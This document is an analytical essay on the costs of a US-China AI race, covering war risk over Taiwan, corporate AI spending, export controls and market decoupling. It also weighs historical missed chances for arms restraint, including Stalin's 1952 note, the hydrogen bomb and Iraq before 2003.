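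A war could also grow out of a dispute over Taiwan's status that didn't begin over chips. For example, a Chinese and a Taiwanese ship might collide, and both governments might demand concessions. An American president who thinks AI will decide the balance of power would be reluctant to accept any settlement that gave Beijing influence over TSMC. A Chinese leader who expects AI to strengthen American forces might prefer a confrontation now to one later, which is the commitment problem again. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a crisis more likely to end in war.

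This is the most plausible way for the race to contribute to a war, because it only requires leaders to value Taiwan somewhat more than before. Several upcoming events could also lead to a crisis. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that Xi has ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, that the Communist Party holds its congress late that year, and that Taiwan and the United States both elect presidents in 2028.

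### Whether the chips protect Taiwan

Many people have thought of Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield". China has a reason not to destroy fabs that supply its own factories, and the United States has a reason to defend fabs it can't replace. Each country's reason depends on how much it needs Taiwan's chips.

| Who depends on Taiwan's advanced chips | China's reason to spare the fabs | China's reason to deny them to America | America's reason to defend them |
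|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| The United States but not China | Weaker | Strong | Strong |
| Neither country | Weaker | Weak | Weaker |

The present situation is close to the middle row. China has more to gain from denying America the chips than it did when both countries could buy them freely, but America also has more reason to fight for them. Aidan Powers-Riggs, who co-wrote the warning about the shield, wrote in DigiChina after the May 2026 summit that economic success had become Taiwan's "best defense against political marginalization". He thinks Trump can't reduce support for Taiwan without endangering America's AI ambitions. The two articles are compatible. Together they imply that the race could make war more or less likely, depending on whether it does more to tempt China or to convince China that America would fight.

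American plants would eventually weaken both effects. If China expected this, it might want to attack while the United States still depended on Taiwan, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a "shrinking window of opportunity". But most of TSMC's newest capacity is staying in Taiwan, so the window would shrink slowly and China would have no obvious deadline.

Taiwan has to decide how much of its advantage to share. AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that Taiwan presented itself at a trade show in September as a reliable democratic supplier and signalled that it was willing to share the benefits with like-minded partners. Building a fab abroad can strengthen Taiwan's ties with the host country, but it also makes the island easier to replace as a supplier. The Lowy Institute sees Washington's interest in supporting Intel as a warning that the United States does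 not want to rely on TSMC alone.

Defense Priorities, an American research group that favours military restraint, thinks the shield is weak no matter who buys the chips. It argues that Beijing may accept enormous economic losses rather than lose the chance of unification, and that a great-power war would be far worse for America than losing the chips. It recommends easing tensions with Beijing, partly to gain time to find other suppliers.

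### Sovereignty and the military balance

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, and Xi's remarks to Trump at the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026 concerned Taiwan's political future, not its chips. Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations", according to a Chinese foreign ministry statement that PBS quotes. He warned that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Reuters called the warning stark (*Xi tells Trump that mishandling of Taiwan could spark conflict*, The Citizen, 2026).

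Bloomberg Economics thinks the most likely cause of an invasion is a Chinese belief that Taiwan is about to declare independence or otherwise separate permanently. The military balance affects whether China would risk an invasion. The United States no longer has a decisive advantage near Taiwan, and China has the larger navy. American intentions have also become less clear. Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean* notes that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, spoke in 2025 of being ready to "fight and win". A year later he did not mention Taiwan in his speech and, when asked about a proposed $14 billion arms sale to the island, said the decision was the president's.

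On this view AI is a minor factor, and even Powers-Riggs and Bresnick agree that politics will matter most to Beijing. An agreement on AI would leave the dispute over sovereignty and the military balance largely unchanged. But the possible loss is so large that even a minor factor can add substantially to the expected harm.

### What a blockade or war would cost

| Estimate | Date | Blockade | War |
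|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | 2022 | $2 trillion | – |
| Bloomberg Economics | January 2024 | $5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | February 2026 | 5.3% of world GDP, or about $5.9 trillion | 9.6% of world GDP, or $10.6 trillion |

The Rhodium figure, which Fortune cites, counts economic activity directly at risk and leaves out sanctions and knock-on effects. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) gives the 2024 figures.

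For its 2026 estimate, Bloomberg Economics combined three kinds of damage over one year. It first assumed that factories would cut output in line with the chip shortage, which in a war would reduce production of advanced electronics outside China by 75%. It then added lost trade, assuming no trade between the United States and China and 50% tariffs between China and America's allies. Finally, it modelled a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Where an industry suffered from both missing chips and lost exports, Bloomberg counted only the larger loss.

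In this model, a war reduces GDP by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea. Taiwan's loss of 40% is an assumption based on other modern wars. The total may be too high, because the fighting might last only a few months and companies could draw on stockpiles. It may also be too low, because it excludes shortages of Chinese minerals, the use of nuclear weapons and strikes on either side's homeland. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP. All of these figures exclude the value of lives lost.

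### From a small probability to an expected loss

If a war over Taiwan would cost $10 trillion, a race that raised the probability of war by one percentage point would have an expected cost of $100 billion. The expected cost would be $10 billion if the race added a tenth of a point, and $500 billion if it added five points. Nobody has measured how much the race changes the probability of war. Bloomberg Economics calls that probability low for now but doesn't put a number on it. The race might even reduce the probability by making America more determined to defend Taiwan.

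If American dependence on Taiwan's chips adds one percentage point to the probability of war, and a mutual limit on AI would have removed 0.3 points of that, misjudging China would cost $30 billion. The other 0.7 points would have remained because companies would still have bought the same chips for commercial AI. A cap on computing power would probably remove more of the risk than a limit on government programmes alone, since both countries would need fewer chips. But America would then have less reason to defend Taiwan, which could cancel some of the benefit.

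## Economic costs and what the money could have done

A race costs money even if it never leads to a war. Discussions of that cost often mix up four things:

- money that companies and governments spend only because of the race;
- losses from restrictions, such as sales that export controls prevent and minerals that a rival withholds in return;
- losses from a divided world market, in which each side makes for itself what it used to buy more cheaply from the other;
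- opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best use that somebody gave up.

Opportunity cost is a way of valuing the money spent on the race, so adding it to the spending would count the same dollars twice. If a government spends $1 billion on the race and would otherwise have funded medical research worth $3 billion to the public, the loss is $3 billion minus the value of whatever the race produced.

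### What companies and governments spend

Most of the money comes from companies. The American figures below are forecasts from October 2026, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected from company statements. *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same total. The Chinese figures come from *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (Yicai Global, 2026) and *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

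| Company | Period | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2026 | $220 billion |
| Google | 2026 | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | 2026 | $170 billion |
| Meta | 2026 | $135–145 billion |
| All four | 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Tencent | Third quarter of 2026 | 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) |
| Alibaba | Third quarter of 2026 | 50.5 billion yuan (about $8 billion) |

The four American companies spent more than $210 billion in that same quarter, about ten times as much as Tencent and Alibaba.

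Governments spend far less directly than the companies do. For the 2026 fiscal year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, and civilian agencies have been spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. Even several times that total would be small beside the companies' budgets. China publishes no military AI budget, but in 2021 researchers at Georgetown University estimated from procurement contracts that its armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The Chinese state seems to matter more in civilian investment. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that it would provide about 400 billion of the 600–700 billion yuan invested in AI in China that year.

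None of these totals is the cost of the race. Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it invested in the third quarter. Most of the AI spending pays for computing power that customers want to buy. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI alongside the enormous spending. Amazon believes its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

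The price of a chip also overstates what society gives up to make it. Nvidia earned an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so about two thirds of what customers paid was profit. That profit moved money from Amazon's and Microsoft's shareholders to Nvidia's without using up any steel, electricity or labour.

The investments may still turn out badly. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after running their businesses and paying for investments, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. But if Meta misjudges its customers and builds a data centre nobody needs, that is an ordinary business mistake that the commercial baseline would have included.

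### How much of the spending comes from rivalry

The table starts from $730 billion, the middle of the four companies' forecast, and assumes that some share of this spending exists only because the American and Chinese governments are rivals. The companies still get something for the extra money, so the table shows the loss if each extra dollar earns them 80 cents and if it earns them 20 cents.

| Share due to state rivalry | Extra spending | Loss if a dollar earns 80 cents | Loss if a dollar earns 20 cents |
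|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36.5 billion | $7 billion | $29 billion |
| 20% | $146 billion | $29 billion | $117 billion |
| 50% | $365 billion | $73 billion | $292 billion |

The largest loss is 40 times the smallest, and nobody has measured either the share or the earnings. These losses equal the cost of misjudging China only if an agreement would have ended the rivalry's entire effect. If it would have ended half the effect, the cost would be half of each loss.

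Companies' statements to investors suggest a low share. Fitzgerald notes that executives at Amazon and Google never mentioned superintelligence when they presented their results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the investment "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and talked about revenue. But companies have reasons to cite commercial motives to investors and patriotic ones to officials (OpenAI warned the White House about China in 2025), so their behaviour is better evidence than their statements.

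The American companies hardly changed their spending plans after the two presidents met in September and agreed to talk about AI. Their combined forecast was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its forecast because of late deliveries, while Meta raised the bottom of its range. This is a weak test of how spending would respond to restraint, since the summit did little to slow the race.

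In China, rivalry can even reduce spending. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November that changing rules on computing power might lead the company to lower its long-term data-centre targets, according to 饶. Counting only the spending that rivalry adds would miss such cases.

Subsidies are easier to trace. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories. Branstetter (2024) writes in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* that the Biden administration sold the law partly as a hedge against dependence on imported advanced chips. The pandemic chip shortage also helped it pass. Even if rivalry explained all $39 billion, that is only about 5% of one year's spending by the four companies, and the government is paying it out over several years.

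Duplicated chip factories also give some indication of the cost of racing. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said in 2022 that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan. An economist could attribute that extra cost to politics, but would still have to work out how much was due to the AI race rather than to tariffs or the fear of a war over Taiwan.

For American companies, the evidence supports the top row of the table better than the bottom row. The share is probably higher for China because the government pays for more of the investment, though Beijing also supports industries such as solar panels and electric cars, which have nothing to do with a race for superintelligence.

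### What else the money could have bought

The opportunity cost of the race depends on whose money was spent. Five per cent of the four companies' spending is $36.5 billion, more than eight times the World Health Organization's core budget for 2026 and 2027 combined. But Amazon would not have given its money to the WHO. Without the race, it would probably have built something else or returned the money to its shareholders. Congress, however, could have spent the Pentagon's $13.4 billion on vaccines or on research into controlling AI.

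The race also uses up scarce resources. Alibaba attributes part of its higher spending to more expensive chip components. Yicai Global reports that Tencent expects equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028. If rivalry between governments raises demand for chips, a university buying a few for cancer research also has to pay more, and that loss won't appear in any AI company's accounts.

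### What the fall in AI shares says

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November alone. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn. If investors now think data centres will earn less than they cost, the right-hand column of the table becomes more realistic.

Investors were also concerned about how companies would finance their plans and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres, according to Reuters. Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after it announced record results, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), which also mentions an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had just resigned as chief executive, and the board did not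 intend to reinstate him, according to Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (2026). Investors in China were also unimpressed as Tencent's and Alibaba's spending soared, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026).

The fall in share prices does not show that state rivalry caused the excess investment, because companies could have overinvested for other reasons. It also should not be added to the wasted spending, because lower share prices reflect investors' estimate of that same waste. But the fall may affect policy. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, so a president who agreed to a strict limit on AI would risk a fall in millions of voters' savings.

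### Sales lost to export controls

After the United States restricted sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, could not ship $2.5 billion of chips that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Adding the three figures would overstate the loss, because the write-off partly covers chips whose lost sales are counted in the other two. According to The Decoder, Huang put the whole Chinese market at $50 billion, but he was campaigning against the controls.

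By late 2026 the Chinese market mattered much less to Nvidia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October and then stopped shipping them. Those sales were 2% of its revenue, which had doubled in a year. Washington had approved the sales, so they did not end because it refused to license them. As long as AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can use most of the same factory capacity to make chips for other customers.

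Other suppliers have found it harder to replace Chinese customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve study revised in February 2025, found that American companies affected by export controls struggled to find new buyers at home or in friendly countries. Their profits, employment and borrowing from banks fell. In the twenty days after new controls, their shares did 2.5% worse than the researchers' model predicted, a loss in market value that Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, puts at $130 billion. This is investors' estimate of all the profits the companies would lose in future years, so it isn't comparable to one year's sales.

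ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete end to American chip sales in China and estimates that American companies would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year. They spend nearly 18% of their revenue on research and development, so their research budgets would shrink by about $14 billion. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* adds that chipmakers have huge fixed costs, so selling fewer chips raises their cost per chip.

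ITIF wants to keep controls to a minimum, and a complete cut-off goes far beyond current policy. In ITIF's mildest scenario, which only blacklists certain Chinese companies, the first-year loss is $7.7 billion. The model assumes that foreign companies would make every sale American companies lost, with South Korean firms gaining the most. So most of the $77 billion would be a loss to the United States but not to the world.

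The Cairo Review estimates that the controls have cost the industry "hundreds of billions of dollars" but gives no breakdown. Whatever the correct figure, only the cost of controls that an agreement would have relaxed counts as a cost of misjudging China.

### Retaliation and replacement

The US Geological Survey estimated in November 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on exports of gallium and germanium would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion. China announced such a ban two weeks later. Its restrictions on rare earths did more visible damage. In May 2025 Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. No official total exists for these losses, and the tariff war probably caused most of them.

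China also pays to replace foreign chips with its own. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Oxman (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Beijing was preparing up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry. Chinese companies are also shifting spending to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026).

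Tencent gets chips for those 15 billion yuan, so it loses only the difference in what the money buys. If Chinese chips did two thirds as much work per yuan as American ones, that loss would be equivalent to 5 billion yuan. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the restrictions might also delay the company's next model. An American official who wants to slow China would count that delay as a success. But if China would have accepted a limit, the United States could have obtained a slowdown without losing sales.

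Some of the spending will pay off later. A study reported by CEPA found that American controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. Those innovations reduce China's loss, but they also reduce what the United States gets in return for its own losses.

### A divided world market

If the separation went much further, both countries and many others would be permanently less productive. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, and the consulting firm BCG estimated that giving every region its own complete chip supply chain would take $1 trillion of initial investment and another $45–125 billion a year, according to CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*. They estimated that chips would cost 35–65% more.

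The International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021) estimates that decoupling could cost many economies around 5% of GDP by reducing trade in high-technology goods, shifting workers and capital into less productive industries, and slowing the spread of foreign knowledge. The IMF's *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (2023) puts the long-run cost of divided trade at between 0.2% and 7% of world GDP, and at 8–12% for some countries if technology split as well. With world GDP at about $110 trillion, the range for trade is roughly $220 billion to $7.7 trillion a year.

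These studies describe blocs that trade little with each other, and the United States and China still trade far more than that. An AI agreement would also have left the tariffs in place. It might have prevented some of the later chip controls and China's responses to them, but their cost would be a small fraction of even the lower IMF figure.

### Comparison with the Cold War

*Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings Institution study edited by Stephen Schwartz, calculated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1996 dollars) on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, or 29% of its military spending. About 7% of the money went on building the bombs, and more than half went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines to deliver them.

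In today's money, the $5.5 trillion that the United States spent on nuclear weapons averages roughly $200 billion a year, less than a third of what four American technology companies are investing in 2026. But rivalry with other states explains nearly all of the nuclear spending, and the weapons had no commercial market. If rivalry accounts for 20% of the AI investment, the comparable figure for 2026 is $146 billion. Part of the nuclear spending also bought deterrence that the United States might have wanted under any agreement, so not all of the $5.5 trillion can be counted as avoidable.

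After the Cold War, American defence spending fell from about 5% of GDP in 1990 to 3% in 2000, while the federal budget moved from a deficit of nearly 4% of GDP to a surplus of more than 2%. The defence cuts account for about a third of that improvement, and a booming economy explains much of the rest. The IMF economists Malcolm Knight, Norman Loayza and Delano Villanueva estimated in *The Peace Dividend* (1996) that high military spending slows growth and that cutting it would bring substantial long-run gains, though they acknowledged that earlier studies had disagreed. The gains took time, and regions that depended on military contracts, such as southern California, lost many jobs first.

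An AI agreement would free little public money, because governments are spending little on AI. Companies would keep most of the savings and might invest them in more profitable AI products.

### Whether rivalry pays for itself

Defenders of the race can point to useful technology that rivalry produced. In the early 1960s the Apollo programme bought about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States, when few other customers could afford them. This helped the young chip industry lower its prices. An AI race might similarly fund research that no company would pay for.

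Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found in *Moonshot: Public R&D and Growth* (2025) that NASA's contracts increased output and employment in the industries that received them, but by about as much as other government spending does. If so, the space race was a reasonable but unexceptional use of public money, and a government could have had similar benefits without a rival. The economic argument for racing is weaker still for AI, whose developers already have plenty of customers and private investors.

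### The price of delay

Restraint also has a cost, because people would wait longer for the benefits of better AI. If a limit delayed more capable systems by two years, and those systems would have been worth 1% of American GDP each year to patients, workers and customers, on top of what developers earned, the delay would cost about $300 billion a year, or $600 billion in total. The money saved by not racing would rarely make up for this, and only the worst case in the earlier table, a loss of $292 billion a year, comes close.

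Estimates of the benefits should subtract the damage the same systems would do. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that accidents and misuse will reduce the gains from AI, and that a country that manages these risks well could overtake an earlier leader. If such incidents cost 0.3% of GDP a year, the cost of the delay falls to $420 billion. It falls further if the limit leaves today's models available, since many hospitals and companies have yet to make full use of them.

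In economic terms alone, then, accepting a willing rival's offer of restraint could be a bad bargain. The case for accepting it depends on the disasters it would prevent. To justify a delay costing $600 billion, a limit would have to lower the probability of a $10 trillion disaster, about the cost of a war over Taiwan, by six percentage points. If the disaster cost a full year of world GDP, a reduction of about half a percentage point would be enough.

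The same comparison works for lives. About 60 million people die each year. If the delayed systems would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a two-year delay would lead to 1.2 million more deaths. The limit would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than 0.015 percentage points. If AI would have prevented 10% of all deaths, the limit would have to lower that risk by more than 0.15 points. A limit on government programmes alone might not achieve even that while companies kept competing, but it would also delay very few medicines.

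## Judging after the fact whether the rival would have agreed

Historians can sometimes establish, decades later, whether a rival would have accepted a limit, but the government that raced can seldom tell at the time because its own policy makes the evidence unreliable.

### Why the mistake hides itself

A government that trusts a cheating rival usually learns of the cheating eventually. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's leading scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

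Racing a willing rival brings no such correction:

1. A rival that would hold back only in return for restraint will race once the other side races.
2. A rival that would never hold back will race too.
3. The government therefore sees the same behaviour from both kinds of rival, and takes it as proof of what it already believed.

Suppose an official sees a 30% chance that the rival is willing to accept restraint. If the official's country races, a willing rival would race too 95% of the time, and an unwilling one always would. Seeing the rival race should lower the official's estimate only to 29%. An official who becomes much more certain that the rival was unwilling is treating very weak evidence as strong. Rendall and colleagues fear that this could happen with China, which they think may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

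The official would learn far more by holding back for a trial period, as Kydd's account of how states learn from each other's behaviour suggests. If a willing rival would match the trial 90% of the time and an unwilling one 20%, the official's estimate that the rival is willing rises from 30% to 66% when the rival matches it and falls to 5% when it doesn't.

Misplaced trust in a rival can take years to prove. Soviet cheating on biological weapons went unproven for 17 years, although an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk aroused American suspicion in 1979. A mistaken decision to race can also come to light, because a rival that fears the technology for its own reasons may hold back even while the other side races.

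The argument can also be abused by treating every weapon the rival builds as a reply to someone else's and every offer it makes as sincere, so that nothing it does could show it was unwilling. The opposite belief can be just as hard to disprove if every weapon is taken as a sign of hostility and every offer as a trick. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, cites a finding that Cold War scholars put neither the expansionist nor the defensive theory of Soviet behaviour in a form that evidence could refute.

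A claim that a rival would have agreed to restraint can be refuted if it specifies who would have agreed and when, because such people often leave records. A secret order by the rival to build the weapon, signed before the other side had decided anything, would count heavily against the claim, as would instructions to drag out talks until the weapon was ready. Anyone who makes the claim should be able to name the records that would change their mind. While those records stay closed, often nobody knows whether the rival would have agreed.

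### Criteria for a missed opportunity

In *Anatomy of Mistrust*, the political scientist Deborah Welch Larson studied five possible turning points, beginning with the two years after Stalin's death. According to a description on the bookseller Menrva Books' site, she argues that American and Soviet goals were often compatible and that distrust prevented agreements the two countries could have reached. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Larson (1997) defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that both sides preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement.

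That definition covers agreements that nobody thought of at the time, so it needs some discipline. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six rules for "what if" arguments in 1996, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*. The argument should state exactly what changes and what follows from it. The reasons linking the two should not contradict each other or the change itself. It should alter as few known facts as possible, fit established theory and statistics, and have implications that someone can test. Applied to Larson's definition, these rules suggest four criteria:

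- **A specific offer or opening.** A speech in favour of peace is too vague, because nobody can say what accepting it would have meant.
- **Leaders with the authority and a motive to accept.** Scientists or diplomats who wanted a deal are not enough.
- **A small change that would have sufficed**, such as a reply to a letter or a test postponed by six months.
- **Evidence from the rival's internal records** that its leaders would have agreed and meant to comply.

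Even a case that does well on each criterion can be unlikely overall. Lebow points out that five steps with a 50% chance each have a 3% chance of all happening. Suppose a lasting agreement required that an offer was sincere, that the other side would have accepted its terms, that negotiators would have settled the inspections, and that both sides would have complied. If each step had a 60% chance if the earlier ones happened, the chance of a lasting agreement is 13%.

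Small changes to history can also have large side effects. Lebow imagines Richard Nixon winning the 1960 election and then bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. But Nixon might already have sent American troops to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961, leaving no communist Cuba to put missiles in. Virmajoki is less troubled by this. In his view, we can ask whether a car crash at a lower speed would have hurt anyone without explaining why the driver was going more slowly. His approach works for asking whether a rival would have agreed to restraint. Lebow's warning matters more for the decades that follow, since a later quarrel could have destroyed the agreement anyway.

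The wording of the question also affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent end had become impossible. Logically these are the same question, but the experts thought a different outcome had remained possible for longer when they considered the violent alternatives. A panel looking for missed chances should therefore ask the question both ways.

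Internal records are the best evidence, but they have gaps. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries but found no hard evidence of the motives for some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Khrushchev had told different officials what each wanted to hear. The records did cast doubt on Kennedy's influential belief that Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba because he doubted American resolve. Later evidence suggested that Khrushchev sent them in secret because he expected Kennedy to stop them.

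### Stalin's note on Germany

On 10 March 1952 the Soviet Union sent the United States, Britain and France a draft peace treaty for Germany, which had been two states since 1949. Under the proposal, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Soviet Draft of a German Peace Treaty*, the four powers would negotiate with a new all-German government, all foreign troops would leave, and the united country would stay out of alliances.

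The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, believed that Stalin only wanted to keep West Germany out of a planned western European army. The Western governments replied that free elections had to come first and that a united Germany must be free to choose its allies. Their reply was meant for German voters as well as Stalin. In a telegram reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, the American high commissioner, John McCloy, reported that Germans tended to examine Stalin's note as a serious offer. He thought they were sceptical but might change their minds if the West seemed to oppose unification.

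Historians have since read many of the Soviet files and still disagree. Some point to the Foreign Ministry's drafts, which officials revised for months, as evidence that Stalin really wanted a neutral Germany. Ruggenthaler's *Wielki blef Stalina* ("Stalin's Big Bluff") draws on the files of the Soviet leadership and reaches the opposite conclusion. One diplomat recalled that Stalin approved the note only after asking whether the Americans were certain to reject it, but the story reached print second-hand, decades later. In April 1952 Stalin told East Germany's leaders to organise their own state, but this was after the Western reply, so it could reflect either disappointment or his plan from the start.

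Shimizu's *“Stalin's Note” and the Cold War* (2008) describes the two camps and explains why the opened archives did not reconcile them. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *A missed chance for reunification?*, most historians now share Adenauer's suspicion, though a few still see a missed chance.

Stalin's note made a specific offer that he had complete authority to carry out, and the Western powers could have tested it by agreeing to a conference. His motive remains in doubt. Adenauer and his allies probably preferred half of Germany in their camp to a whole Germany outside it. If so, they would have refused even a sincere offer because of what they wanted for Germany, and the case doesn't meet Larson's definition.

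### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, President Truman had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. His scientific advisers opposed a crash programme. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested first inviting other countries to pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect a violation without inspectors, because a country that built the bomb would need to test it. Truman didn't make the offer, and on 31 January 1950 he announced that the work would continue.

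The United States had a second chance to ask in 1952, before its first hydrogen bomb test. A State Department panel led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer suggested postponing the test and proposing to the Soviet Union that neither country hold one. The United States went ahead with the test on 1 November.

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later Kennedy's national security adviser, called this a missed chance in 1982. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have safely held back. If the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway, he reasoned, the United States could have responded after the first Soviet test and relied on its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs in the meantime.

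For a long time historians could study only the American side of the question. In the Cold War International History Project's *CWIHP Bulletin 4*, the historian David Holloway complained that Soviet nuclear policy had not been studied as thoroughly as American policy. On the main point, records released since the Soviet collapse support those who were suspicious of the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1946, and in 1948 the government assigned more of them to it, including the young Andrei Sakharov. But the government ordered the development of a specific design in February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, so his decision may have sped up the Soviet programme even though it did not start it.

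Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, from building the bomb. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it. Sakharov had become a prominent dissident by then and had no wish to flatter Stalin or the arms race. He had worked on the bomb programme but did not sit in on Stalin's political decisions, so his claim is an informed inference about what Stalin would have done.

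Sakharov's testimony weakens Bundy's argument more than York's. If Sakharov was right, a pledge would have failed while Stalin lived. But York argued that America could safely find out whether Stalin would agree, and that argument doesn't depend on Stalin having been willing.

As with multiple warheads, Washington never made the offer, so there is no Soviet response to judge. It is unclear whether a delay would have helped. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test, so postponing it by half a year would have meant dealing with different leaders, though nobody could have known that in November 1952. A year after Stalin's death, his successor as premier, Georgy Malenkov, warned that a new world war would mean the end of civilisation, but his colleagues soon made him back down.

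### The German atomic programme

When German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had excellent scientists, access to uranium and an army research programme by the autumn of 1939.

In early 1942, the German army concluded that its nuclear research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and handed most of the work to a civilian council. The Manhattan Project began its expansion that same year and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The German effort had fewer than a hundred scientists at its core and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. British intelligence had begun to doubt the danger of a German bomb by early 1944, and papers that an American mission captured in Strasbourg that November largely ended the fear of one.

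The Allies were wrong about how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, but they did not miss a chance at an agreement. Hitler never offered to limit his program, and no Allied leader could have relied on such an offer in the middle of the war. Germany gave up the larger effort because of its cost and the time it would take. If its leaders had learned how close the Americans were, they might have revived it.

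The nearest thing to an opening was a 1941 visit by Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in the German programme, to his former mentor Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg later suggested that he had hoped scientists on both sides could agree not to build the bomb. But in unsent letters that his family released in 2002, Bohr recalled a strong impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Historians still argue about Heisenberg's intentions, but even if his account is true, the visit fails the second criterion because he had no power to bind Hitler.

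Evidence that a rival was behind does not show that it would have accepted a limit. This was true of the Soviet Union in the missile gap, and it would be true of China if it turned out to have had fewer chips than Washington thought.

### Iraq before 2003

Iraq is closer to a willing rival, although other countries had imposed the limits on its weapons after the Gulf War of 1991. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March.

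Inspectors who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion reported in 2004 that it had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by 1996. Their evidence was about as close to a rival's internal records as anyone gets, and included captured documents, interviews with officials and the interrogation of Saddam Hussein.

Iraq had done much of its weapons destruction secretly and without proper records, so it could not prove what it had destroyed. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He also exposed how much it had hidden, and American officials later cited his defection mainly as proof of Iraqi deceit. A Senate inquiry found in 2004 that analysts had tended to attribute the lack of evidence of weapons to Iraqi concealment, a habit that can keep a false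 belief alive even when the rival complies.

The suspicious side was right about several things. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and in early 2003 it still had missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Saddam also hoped to restart some of his programmes once sanctions ended, and he wanted Iran to think he might have weapons. It is still uncertain how long he would have complied without sanctions.

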